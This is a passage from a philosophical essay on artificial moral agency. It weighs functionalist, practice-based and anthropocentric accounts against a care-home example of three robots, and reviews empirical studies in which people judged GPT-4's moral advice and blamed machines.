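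Sullins also does not treat chance as a source of freedom. Floridi says that artificial agents are free enough because they are not deterministic and could have acted differently. Menace could have drawn another bead, but that hardly makes its move a free choice. Selmer Bringsjord made a similar point with PERI, a laboratory robot whose program determines whether it holds or drops a globe. He argued that adding a random element would surprise the programmers but would not give PERI a will. Sullins doubts that people have such a will either, since culture, education and brain chemistry shape their choices, so he does not require it of robots.

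The word "only" is a problem because whether an explanation needs to mention an intention can depend on what the person explaining knows. A resident may be unable to explain robot A's refusal without ascribing to it a concern for her safety, while an engineer can explain it from an entry in a table. If the resident's inability is enough to make the robot an agent, its agency depends on her ignorance. If even someone who knows how the robot works must mention an intention to explain what it does, the standard is much better, but it is also close to modest internalism.

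### Is a "system" a human invention?

Coeckelbergh doubts that Floridi and Sanders's account is free of anthropocentrism, as they claim, because people invented the word "system" for things they make, and somebody has to decide which parts belong to a system and where it ends. He also accuses Floridi and Sanders of a "philosophy of suspicion", in which experts tell ordinary people that the moral differences they perceive between humans, dogs and robots are illusions. In his view, Floridi and Sanders share with the internalists they criticise the dogma that we can have full access to reality, whether it is described as mental states or as system states.

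The point about the word is correct but proves little. "Planet" is also a human term, and astronomers had to decide what it covers, but their decision does not affect Jupiter's mass. People can invent a concept without making human experience the standard for applying it, and Floridi and Sanders need to avoid only the latter. Their account is more open to the charge of anthropocentrism where people choose the level of description and the tolerance, because those choices help decide what is a moral agent and whether it is good.

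Coeckelbergh's charge of dogmatism is unfair. Floridi says that people always define a thing at some level of description, never as it is in itself, which is close to the opposite of claiming full access to reality. Coeckelbergh's objection from common sense is stronger. He says that when people perceive moral agency in someone, they also hold that individual responsible, so an account that separates the two departs from ordinary practice. But ordinary practice is less uniform than he suggests. Floridi notes that parents tell small children they have done wrong long before they regard them as responsible.

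### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Another theory that relies on behaviour makes no claim about what agency is. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, published in 2020, defends "ethical behaviourism" as a theory of how to recognise moral status, and so of moral patients. He argues as follows:

1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
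2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

A robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a dog, for instance, if it consistently shows the behaviour that justifies our beliefs about a dog's moral status, such as yelping and recoiling when hurt. Danaher accepts that a being's status may ultimately depend on its capacity to feel. He claims only that behaviour is sufficient evidence of that capacity. He argues that even brain scans depend on behaviour, because scientists learn which brain activity accompanies pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel.

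Danaher accepts that behaviour can deceive. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running and jumping. You conclude from his inconsistent behaviour that he was faking, without inspecting his pain. Danaher would test robots the same way.

Danaher states his principle of comparison in terms of "rights and duties", so it extends naturally to agency: if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral duties, we should ascribe those duties to it. But the standard for agency is much higher than the standard for moral status. Danaher thinks robots could soon qualify for moral status partly because animals already have it. Few people think that dogs have moral duties, so a robot would have to match a competent human adult to qualify as a moral agent.

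Evidence about feelings also differs from evidence about moral reasons. Danaher says nobody could ever confirm that something that behaved like a person was a zombie, because any evidence against its having feelings would be weaker than the evidence of its behaviour. That may be right about feelings, but an engineer who opens robot A can confirm that moral reasons do not cause its conduct. Danaher could accept the engineer's evidence, because he counts the functional operations of a brain as behaviour in a broad sense. But under his theory we would then no longer judge robots by their outward conduct alone.

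*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique of the theory, argues that the theory's strongest version relies on inference to the best explanation. On that version, a robot's behaviour supports the belief that it has moral reasons only if having them best explains the behaviour. Michael Hauskeller had objected that a robot's design and programming always provide another explanation. Danaher answers much as Powers answered Johnson, and adds that selective breeding and genetic engineering come close to design. His answer does not help when someone finds a particular mechanism, such as a table of replies, that accounts for everything the robot said.

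### The verdict on the three robots

The threshold treats the three refusals alike, since each protects the resident and tells only the nurse. A single refusal cannot show that a robot adapts, so whether the robots are moral agents depends on what they do over a longer period. With a small table, robot A repeats itself for weeks and is not an agent. With a table like the one in Block's machine, it would seem to learn from the resident, and it would be a moral agent at her level but not at the engineer's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky et al., 2008) compares the user's level with the designer's in this way. It concludes that an agent controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

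Robot B creates a worse problem for Floridi and Sanders. If its designers fixed the weights it gives to safety and privacy, it never revises its rules, so on their account it is not an agent, even though it refuses because of the risk to the resident. Yet an email filter that learns from its user's corrections would be a moral agent. It is hard to see why a robot must be able to revise its priorities to act on them. Sullins's conditions give a more sensible result, since robot B's program can fairly be described as showing concern for safety and privacy, although an engineer might still say that the calculation explains the refusal well enough without mentioning concern.

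Robot C is an agent at a level that includes its training, because training changed how it responds. If the manufacturer fixed the network before delivery, the robot may still keep a record of its conversations and answer differently as the record grows. The resident will say it has learned. An engineer who can read the record may say that the rules are the same as on the first day and only the input has changed, as with the beads in Menace's boxes. Danaher would not need to decide which of them is right, but he would want to see robot C deal consistently with far more than one fall before giving it a nurse's duties.

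## The practice-based account: whether to include machines in blame and accountability

A care home has to decide whether its robot may report a fall without asking a nurse, whether staff should listen to its objections, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Behdadi and Munthe think people can settle these questions without first deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. They want philosophers to stop asking which conditions a moral agent must meet and ask instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming and sharing responsibility for a task.

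They give two reasons for changing the question. First, the older debate is confused. Some writers call anything that can do wrong a moral agent, while others also require that it be a proper target of blame. New terms such as "quasi responsibility" and "surrogate agency" have made it even harder to tell who disagrees with whom. Second, the debate is "practically inert". An internalist who accepts Johansson's "as if" rule will treat a robot that behaves like a conscientious nurse just as a functionalist does, so their disagreement makes no difference to the home.

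The charge of confusion is fair, but better definitions would also remove the confusion. The charge of inertia is too strong, because it depends on the internalist having only the robot's behaviour to go on. An internalist who has read an engineer's report on robot A will advise the home differently. The older debate has also continued. Formosa and colleagues still sort artificial systems by whether they have basic, autonomous or moral agency, and conclude that current ones lack genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, one practical consequence is that it would be pointless to ask such a robot to reconsider its goals.

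### Resentment and its rules

The idea that responsibility is a practice owes most to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". If a nurse shuts a door on a resident's hand, it hurts as much whether the nurse did it by accident or out of spite, but the resident will resent it only if it was done out of spite. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the good or ill will that people show one another in ordinary relationships. *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility* (Beglin, 2024) explains that Strawson thought these attitudes reflect a natural way of relating to other people, the participant attitude, though philosophers widely agree that his account of it is incomplete. The alternative is an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage or treat. Staff may take this attitude to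 a resident who hits out because of his dementia.

Many of Strawson's followers define a responsible agent as a fitting target of these responses. In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi similarly describes moral agents as beings that participate in responsibility practices.

Like Coeckelbergh's anthropocentric account, this one starts from how people respond to one another, but a practice has rules that can show a response was mistaken. If a gust of wind slammed the door, the resident should stop resenting the nurse, however spiteful he looked. A practice also has purposes. *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger* (Brandenburg, 2019) discusses accounts on which blame communicates with wrongdoers and helps to develop their moral agency. On these accounts, a responsible agent can understand blame and is generally sensitive to this effect. Scolding robot A achieves neither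 purpose if its table stays the same, even if it looks ashamed and the resident feels that she has got through to it, so a more contrite voice would not make it a better target of blame.

### Robots that keep the rules

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, uses Strawson's method to argue that some robots could be morally responsible:

1. A morally responsible agent is one that has the capacity our responsibility practices reflect.
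2. That capacity is the ability to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms, for whatever reasons.
3. A robot could have this ability.
4. So a robot could be morally responsible and, if responsibility is what membership requires, a member of the moral community.

Gogoshin defends the second premise by arguing that people know little about each other's motives. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, so they praise a man who helps a stranger only to impress onlookers. They do question wrongdoers, but the answers are often rationalisations. Blame also mainly affects behaviour. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. Breaking the promise was wrong whether or not the friend resents it. The friend's resentment is unpleasant for the man, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, but it is not the moral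 reason he ignored. Gogoshin concludes that people use praise and blame to program one another.

This shows that people are bad at detecting reasons, but not that reasons don't matter to their practices of praise and blame. When people learn that the helpful man was showing off, they take back some of their praise. Courts distinguish murder from manslaughter by what the killer intended. Gogoshin accepts that theories of praise and blame make such distinctions, and replies that people cannot apply them well enough in practice. But a rule that people apply imperfectly is still one of their rules. The premise also has the odd consequence that a lifelong swindler might be less responsible than a well-behaved robot. Gogoshin accepts that, on this premise, adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, although people treat them as responsible.

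Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether the third premise is true, but takes some encouragement from self-driving cars. The standard is fairly modest, because a robot need only meet the expectations of its social role. Robot B might meet those of a night attendant even if it had nothing useful to say about grief. Robot A would fail to meet them because its small table has no entry for ordinary events, such as a resident spilling her tea.

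Gogoshin also concedes that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum", because a robot cannot feel guilt or be a proper object of forgiveness, and that people might use robots as scapegoats. Gogoshin replies that being responsible is different from being someone it makes sense to blame. For wrongdoers who cannot make amends, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would take on the wrongdoer's obligations and help the victim. These would also serve people who cannot answer fully for what they do because of addiction, mental disorder or poverty. A robot might still learn from people's disapproval, or repair damage in places too dangerous for humans. The proposal is sensible, but a home could adopt it without believing that robots are responsible, just as someone hurt by a faulty lift needs an apology and compensation even though nobody thinks the lift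 did wrong.

### A decision for the care home

Behdadi and Munthe say that we should decide whether to ascribe moral agency and responsibility to an advanced machine based on the value of its task, the harm it might do to others, and the social effects of letting it share responsibility with people. They compare such machines to children, whom we hold more responsible as they grow up. A care home could apply this approach to one practice at a time.

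If a single nurse covers the home at night and residents who fall sometimes lie on the floor for hours, a robot that reports falls would be very valuable. A resident could die if a fall were hidden, while a needless report would usually cause only embarrassment. So the home might let any robot that proved reliable report falls, and forbid all its robots to promise secrecy.

Asking for reasons is a different practice, and its main purpose in the home is to catch mistakes. Staff could ask robot B why it woke the nurse, because its answer could reveal that it gives privacy too little weight. Robot A's explanation would sound just as good if waking her had been a mistake. Robot C could explain itself too, but staff should not rely on its explanation until an engineer has checked that the reasons it gives are the ones that change its decisions.

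The home can also criticise a robot without blaming it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. J. C. Smart distinguished dispraise from blame. A professor who mentions a young philosopher's poor writing in a letter of recommendation is grading her, much as a shopper grades apples, and is not thereby blaming her. The home could likewise give robot C a poor grade for gossiping and have it retrained, while blaming the manager who put it in the dining room without testing it.

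Behdadi and Munthe also discuss Sven Nyholm's proposal that machines working closely with people should share agency and responsibility with them. In the home, staff might hold robot B answerable for raising the alarm, by asking for its reasons and correcting it, while the nurse answers for what happens next. But if nurses got used to saying the robot had missed something, they might check on residents less often. The home could guard against this by requiring every incident report to name a responsible person.

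With this approach, the home knows what to consider, but not how much weight to give each consideration. Another equally careful home might forbid its robots to report falls because its residents value privacy more. This gap may be unavoidable in ethics, but it means Behdadi and Munthe have only partly supplied the guidance they found missing from the older debate.

### The demarcation problem

Suppose a resident with advanced dementia tells the whole dining room about her neighbour's fall. If the home's responsibility practices include only those who can explain their conduct and respond to objections, they will exclude her and may include robot B. If the home lowers the standard to include her, perhaps to talking and reacting to a reproachful tone, robot C will also qualify, although the home's reasons for including her may not apply to a robot.

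Any criterion that keeps machines out of blame and accountability may also exclude people who should be included, while one that includes all the right people may let in machines that the ethical reasons for inclusion do not cover. Behdadi and Munthe call this the demarcation problem and compare it to the long-running dispute over the moral status of animals. They are unsure how serious it is, and they allow that there might be good ethical grounds for no longer holding some people responsible.

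*Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) urges philosophers to stop rehashing what is supposedly wrong with "impaired agents" and to ask disabled people, addicts and young people how they see their own agency. The same concern applies to the home, which would silence some of its residents if it kept robots out of the complaints procedure by ignoring anyone who could not give a reasoned argument.

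The problem is easier if a being can take part in some ways but not others. Behdadi (2021), in *The Moral Addressor Account of Moral Agency*, argues that we may have reason to treat a being as making moral demands of others, whether or not it is a suitable target of such demands. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, counts young children and nonhuman animals as competent to make moral claims, and the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also mentions adults with late-stage dementia. On this view, the staff need not blame the resident for gossiping, but when they break a promise to her, they should treat her anger as a complaint, not merely a symptom.

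The home could take the reverse position towards robot B, with staff asking it for reasons but not treating an angry tone from it as a grievance. But Behdadi's reason for including the resident is that blaming someone involves having an emotion that conveys something to them. On this account, the resident differs from an angry-sounding robot because she really is angry. This eases the demarcation problem, but only by relying on an inner state.

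### Capacities and practices that shape each other

The rules of a practice can correct an individual's mistakes, but the practice itself may be unjust. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) gives the example of slavery, in which society and the law refused to recognise enslaved people as moral agents although they had all the relevant capacities. The paper's opposite example is a sophisticated AI companion that people treat as a moral agent even though it may lack those capacities.

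Internalists start from capacities, so they can criticise both practices without their verdict depending on local custom. Stenseke objects that people do not routinely check others against a list of capacities. They usually wonder what someone is capable of only after something has gone wrong, and they expect things of a close friend that it would be odd to expect of a stranger. A practice-first approach therefore begins with the expectations in a particular social setting and works back to the capacities someone needs to meet them.

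Stenseke's own theory is that capacities and practices help to create each other. He finds this over natural and cultural history, in each person's development, and in everyday dealings. For example, parents ask a three-year-old why she bit her brother long before she can give a good answer. Being asked teaches her to look for reasons, and as she gets better at giving them, her parents expect more of her. Capacities and practices can each stabilise or revise what it takes to be a moral agent in a given setting. *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency* (Stenseke, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, discusses the relationship between what we know of each other and what we owe each other.

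Stenseke argues that dealings between people and machines are not yet stable and regular enough to produce norms of this kind for society at large. For example, people have no settled expectations about whether a robot that has heard a secret may pass it on to the model that replaces it. Such expectations could develop, and he suggests they need not copy those between human beings.

The theory is a plausible account of how people become moral agents, but it helps less when a being's capacities conflict with how it is treated. Slavery lasted for centuries in some societies, so the stability of a practice does not show that it is right. The obvious reason those societies should have recognised enslaved people as moral agents is that enslaved people could reason and act as well as anyone else. Likewise, the reason to doubt the practice in the case of the AI companion is that the companion may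 lack the relevant capacities. In both of Stenseke's examples, facts about capacities are the grounds for correcting the practice, which suggests that the two sides of his theory do not carry equal weight.

### Why the home still needs the engineer

The main objection to replacing the question is that nobody seems able to decide whether to include a machine without asking about the capacities that the older debate was about. The home's decisions depended on facts about what each robot could do. Asking robot A for its reasons was useless because the explanation came from a table. Blame can communicate something only to a being that can understand it. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, which Gogoshin quotes, Macnamara also requires that the target be able to feel guilt and express it by making amends.

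Behdadi and Munthe say that all the features internalists and functionalists have proposed can still play a part in the discussion, as can the arguments about other minds and about design. But these would become considerations in deciding what to require of people and machines that take part in a practice, rather than conditions in a definition of "moral agent", a term they think the discussion could do without.

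Behdadi's later thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2023), defines moral agency as the competence to participate in responsibility practices, and treats whom to include as a question about what we ought to do. The thesis shifts attention from what is inside an individual to its social setting, but a competence is still something an individual has or lacks. Behdadi also grants that the practice-focused approach may be open to question in *A Practice‐Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, which draws on research into how dogs and related animals play. Gogoshin concedes less to the objection, since the only capacity that matters for responsibility on Gogoshin's account is the capacity to behave reliably.

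The objection shows that the older debate is more useful than Behdadi and Munthe allow. Their question is still the better one for the home to start with, because the capacity that matters depends on the practice. To let a robot report falls, the home needs to know only that it does so reliably. To rely on the robot's explanations, the home also needs to know whether the reasons it gives caused its decision, which is the modest internalist's question. Forgiving the robot may make sense only if it can feel guilt, which no engineer can yet establish. The home could therefore let robot B report falls and explain itself now, and leave the question of forgiveness open.

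## Evidence from human judges

On the anthropocentric account, the best evidence about a robot is how people respond to it. The account's nearest equivalent to a sign of moral competence is that people who interact with the robot under suitable conditions experience it as a moral agent. Coeckelbergh thinks some perceptions are more adequate than others, so suitable conditions presumably include having enough time with the robot and no false beliefs about what it is.

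Researchers have measured people's responses to machines in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. People may rate a machine's moral advice highly, they may think that whoever or whatever produced it is a moral agent, and they may still think so after learning that it was a machine. None of these responses guarantees the others. For example, someone can admire a machine's advice about honesty without thinking that the machine is honest.

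### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test in 2000, ten years before Johansson used one to decide when to hold a robot responsible. Judges compare a human's answers to moral questions with a machine's, and the machine passes if the judges cannot identify it more often than by guessing. The test does not require choosing between ethical theories first, because its standard is how people talk about morality.

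However, a machine can fail this kind of test by behaving better than a human. Suppose a judge reads a month's records of how a nurse and a robot handled residents' secrets, with the names removed. One of them accidentally revealed a secret twice at the end of a long shift, and the other never did. The judge correctly guesses that the discreet one is the robot, so the robot fails.

Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whether the human or the machine is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than the human. This stops penalising good behaviour, but the standard now depends on who the human is. A robot that gossips could pass if the nurse it is compared with gossips at least as much. An overall comparison can also hide a rare disaster. If a robot was kinder than the nurse for a year and then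 ignored one dying resident, a judge who saw only a sample of its conduct might still consider it the better of the two.

Both versions also depend on judges being able to recognise morality. A commenter in *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest*, an online discussion of the proposal, points out that a machine allowed to lie might pass because it is a skilled psychopath, while one not allowed to lie might fail because people confuse moral signalling with morality. If the judge can ask questions freely, the original version seems to require lying, because an honest machine would admit to being a machine when asked.

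Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as the standard at all. They argue that it leaves the evaluation open to deception and that a machine could pass with inadequate reasoning or morally inferior behaviour. They prefer verification through accountable design, in which engineers make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms behind its decisions, so that others can check how it decides as well as what it says.

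Robot B could meet this standard. Robot A is easy to inspect, but an inspector would find no norms in its table. Robot C would fail because nobody designed it to represent norms explicitly, even if it has learned to weigh safety against privacy as well as robot B does. Verification is a better basis than imitation for deciding whether to leave a robot in charge at night, but failing it does not show that a robot lacks moral competence, since no nurse would pass it either.

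The Moral Turing Test still has defenders. Einar Duenger Bohn argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025.

### High marks for the text

For more than twenty years, the test was mainly a subject for philosophers. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to run either version systematically. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, one passage came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and the other from a student in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers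 picked the best of 68 students' answers, but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. For each of ten qualities, the researchers gave each participant a score from −10 (preferred GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (preferred the student in every pair). The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement and −1.17 for virtue. Participants also favored GPT-4 on fairness and trustworthiness, but not on compassion. These differences are statistically significant but not large. A score of −1.17 means that, out of ten pairs, the average participant found GPT-4 more virtuous in only about one more pair than they did the student.

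The researchers then told the participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven pairs out of ten. GPT-4 therefore passed a version of the comparative test but failed a version of the original. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they were better, a problem Allen and his colleagues had feared.

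The study's own figures give little support to the idea that people recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its writing. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages more strongly on moral offences than on breaches of convention, so if quality gave it away, they should have identified it more easily on moral offences. They did slightly better on conventions, with about 73% correct answers against 70%. Style seems more likely to have given it away. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students', and about 70% of participants mentioned length. As many mentioned word choice, although participants gave these reasons only after learning that a machine was involved.

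Style may also explain the high ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the experiment, argues that the writing style of large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4, makes them seem morally superior. If that is right, the participants were partly rating the prose. Fluent writing can make a mediocre moral argument sound wise, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text writes fluently.

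GPT-4 has also done well against professionals. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* used five questions from each of ten newspaper columns. Each participant saw one question with two unlabelled answers, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT running GPT-4. Participants thought better of ChatGPT's advice, but the study did not match the two answers for style.

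In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) did try to match them. They used twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column, and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example. All the dilemmas appeared after GPT-4's release, so his answers could not have been in its training data. The judges in their pilot study were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy.

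When judges rated pieces of advice one at a time, their ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly. When they saw both and had to choose the more useful one, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for people recruited online, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for business students. Only the online group's result differed significantly from an even split. The experts' judgments matter because a defender of the anthropocentric account can expect experts to notice flaws that other people miss. The experts did not reject GPT-4's advice, but only eleven of them chose between the two directly, too few to show whether expertise makes a difference.

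Meincke and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people rated advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from either a representative sample of people or Appiah's column. They caution that some of the columns may have been in the model's training data, in which case it could have learned from Appiah's own answers.

These studies are good evidence that a 2023 model could write moral advice that people valued at least as much as a thoughtful human's. That is an achievement in moral performance, though only on the narrow task of answering a letter. Usefulness is a rough measure even of that performance, because a letter-writer can find advice useful for its tact.

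### Virtuous students who did not exist

Aharoni and colleagues asked participants, among other things, which "responder" was more virtuous and which was the better person. Participants tended to choose GPT-4. But when the researchers asked who had written the passages, only seven of the 286 participants suggested a machine, and 153 said undergraduates. Most participants were therefore praising writers they imagined to be human, so their answers don't show that they perceived GPT-4 as a virtuous agent.

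The participants had just preferred a computer's moral explanations to a human's, but their opinions of actual machines were much less favourable. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.38, and the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62. They leaned towards holding AI systems responsible for the information those systems share, at 3.52, but someone could give that answer while thinking of the company behind the system.

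Thinking that something is good at morality is also different from thinking that it acts for itself, and questionnaires on perceived moral agency often measure the two separately. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) define perceived morality as how far people think something can tell right from wrong and make moral judgements, and perceived agency as how far they think it acts autonomously and intentionally rather than just following instructions. They asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a language model, and to rate the model on both scales and on how human-like, alive, likeable and intelligent it seemed.

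People who saw more agency in the model also saw more morality in it. Those who found it human-like or alive tended to see more agency in it, and this accounted for the whole link between those impressions and perceived morality. People who found the model likeable or intelligent rated its morality higher, but did not rate its agency significantly higher. It seems that someone can regard a program as a good moral adviser without seeing much agency in it.

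A survey of this kind can't establish causation. A human-like manner may make people see agency, or people who already believe in machine agency may find the manner more human. The respondents were also only imagining the conversations. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high morality score as proof that people perceive a moral agent.

### Rating a car, a chatbot and a chimpanzee

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people directly about the moral agency of 26 entities, and the participants knew which ones were machines. The sample was representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated about half of the entities, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Fourteen were AI systems, including ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Tesla car with its "Full Self-Driving" software.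 The other twelve ranged from a plate and a rock to a corporation and an adult human.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome. The moral agency score was the average of the two ratings. The adult human scored 94 and the plate 9. The AI systems ranged from 23 for the Roomba to 55 for the Tesla, which scored about the same as the chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored close to the cat, and every AI system scored well below the corporation.

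People ascribed much less feeling to the same machines. No AI system scored above 17 out of 100 for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock. All of them scored below an ant for moral patiency. Most participants thus seem willing to ascribe some moral agency to something they believe feels almost nothing and cannot be seriously wronged. Formosa and colleagues thought this combination possible, although its popularity is not a reason to think they are right.

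However, some of the ratings may reflect something other than agency. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for the ability to plan and control itself, but fairly low for moral agency. The Tesla came first for moral agency even though it was described as driving "with human supervision". Unlike a board-game program, a car can kill someone, so participants who said that it would be very wrong for the car to harm a person may have been thinking of how bad the harm would be. A plate's score of 9 also suggests that some people will find a little moral agency in anything if asked to.

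One of the study's results is a problem for the anthropocentric account. The more planning or feeling people ascribed to an AI system, the more moral agency they ascribed to it, and the two links were about equally strong. People answered all the questions about an entity on one page, which may have made their answers more consistent than their opinions are. Still, the pattern suggests that people treat a machine's appearance as a clue to its mind, and then judge its moral agency partly by the mind they think it has. If so, the anthropocentric account would replace the internalist standard with the experience of observers who already apply a rough version of that standard.

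### Blaming robots

Experiments on blame come closer to everyday moral life, because participants are told about a wrong and asked who deserves blame for it. Ladak and colleagues review several of them. Shank and DeSanti found that when an AI system makes a racist parole decision, people call the decision morally wrong and hold the system responsible. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a human, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. People blamed the robot, but less than they blamed the human or the corporation for the same decision.

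Monroe and colleagues compared how much blame people gave five wrongdoers who broke a range of norms. An ordinary human and a cyborg received the most blame. An AI in a human body came next, followed by an akratic human (one who acts against his better judgement) and an advanced robot. Even the robot received blame close to the middle of the scale.

These results do not settle whether people hold robots to the same norms as humans. Participants may apply the same norm to the robot but blame it less because they doubt that it could have understood what it was doing, as they would with a child. Or they may think that robots have different duties. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask whether the act was permissible as well as how much blame the agent deserves, and compare the answers for humans and robots. People who judged the act equally wrong in both cases but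 blamed the robot less would be applying the same norm and making an allowance for the robot.

Other experiments in the same review found that blame depends on how a machine seems. People hold crime-prediction software more responsible when it is more autonomous. They also ascribe more thought and language to robots that look more human, and are then more willing to punish those robots. These findings support Coeckelbergh's claim that appearance guides how people assign responsibility. They also support the worry that a company could escape blame by changing how its robot appears. Ladak and colleagues warn that responsibility may shift away from developers.

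Rating a robot's blame on a scale is a weak form of blaming it. A participant who gives a fictional robot 50 out of 100 may feel no resentment towards it and expect no apology. Followers of Strawson would want to know whether people who have lived with a robot and suffered from its conduct respond to it as they respond to one another.

### What changes when people know

People might think well of a machine's advice only because they don't know it came from a machine. To test this, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups in their main experiment, which used the same newspaper dilemmas. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice, labeled by source, and said which was more useful. They chose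 the human's advice 53.2% of the time. The third group did the same without the labels and chose the human's advice 46.3% of the time.

The researchers conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. That may be true, but the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is not a clean measure of it, because the first group answered a different question. Someone can prefer to consult a person and still find the machine's letter more useful than the person's. The comparison between the second and third groups is better, since only the labels differed. Disclosing the source lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points, so most of the regard for its advice remained.

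Moral advice also influences people who know it comes from a machine. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five. The researchers showed its advice to 1,851 Americans, telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. They analysed the 767 who later correctly identified the advice and its stated source, and found that it influenced their moral judgements. Aharoni and colleagues cite research in which such advice had a similar influence whether people attributed it to a language model or a moral advisor.

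But people can follow advice and find it useful without ascribing moral agency to its source, as drivers do with satellite navigation. To show that people still ascribe moral agency after disclosure, an experiment would have to measure that ascription in people who know the source and in people who don't. Meincke and colleagues varied what people knew but asked about usefulness. Ladak and colleagues asked about moral agency, but all their participants knew which entities were machines.

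### Would any of this satisfy Coeckelbergh?

Praise for unlabelled text should not satisfy him, because the judges thought a human had written it and so were not experiencing a machine. Accepting their praise as enough would be like treating a forged letter of apology as evidence of the forger's remorse.

The ratings of moral agency by people who knew they were rating machines come closest to the evidence Coeckelbergh needs. Even the middling scores fit his account, which holds that responsibility comes in degrees. But his account concerns people who actually deal with a robot, and these participants had met most of the entities only as a picture and two sentences, or at best had used them at home. None of them had watched the car make a moral decision.

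A better experiment would take place somewhere like the care home. Residents would live with a robot for several months, knowing that it was a machine and having seen it fail as well as succeed. If it then broke a promise, researchers could test whether the residents demanded an explanation, whether a good one changed their attitude, and whether they treated a nurse who did the same thing differently. If they responded similarly to the robot and the nurse, Coeckelbergh would have strong evidence for at least a degree of virtual moral agency.

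An internalist would still be unconvinced, as the experiment with the ten pairs of passages illustrates. The participants read ten fixed explanations from GPT-4. A machine like robot A, with only those ten entries in its table, would have earned the same scores for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. The scores therefore cannot distinguish a system that weighs moral considerations from one that looks up its answers. Several months in the care home would expose a table that small, but not necessarily a system trained to imitate people.

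Those who judge artificial moral agents by what is inside them can still use human judges' ratings. The ratings measure moral performance and help a care home predict which robots its residents will trust, obey or blame. But when a resident says that a robot refused her request because it cared about her safety, her confidence does not show whether she is right. Someone could begin to check by changing the facts of the case and seeing whether the robot's answer changes for the right reason.

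## Evidence from tests of whether a machine responds to moral reasons

A tester who wants to know why a robot refused a resident's request needs some idea of what moral competence involves. The psychologist Bertram Malle proposed one for robots in 2016. He did not look for a fixed set of criteria that a robot must meet. He divided human moral competence into five elements and asked whether engineers could build robots with one or more of them. In the care home, they would come to something like this:

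1. Moral vocabulary: words and concepts for norms and for breaches of them. The robot would have to tell a broken promise from a forgotten one, and an excuse from an apology.
2. A system of norms: the rules by which a community regulates its members' conduct, some of which outrank others. The robot would have to represent both that it should keep secrets and that it should report injuries, and know which gives way.
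3. Moral cognition and affect: noticing that someone has broken a norm, and evaluating what they did. If a nurse left a resident alone in the bath, the robot would have to notice, and work out whether she was careless or had run to an emergency.
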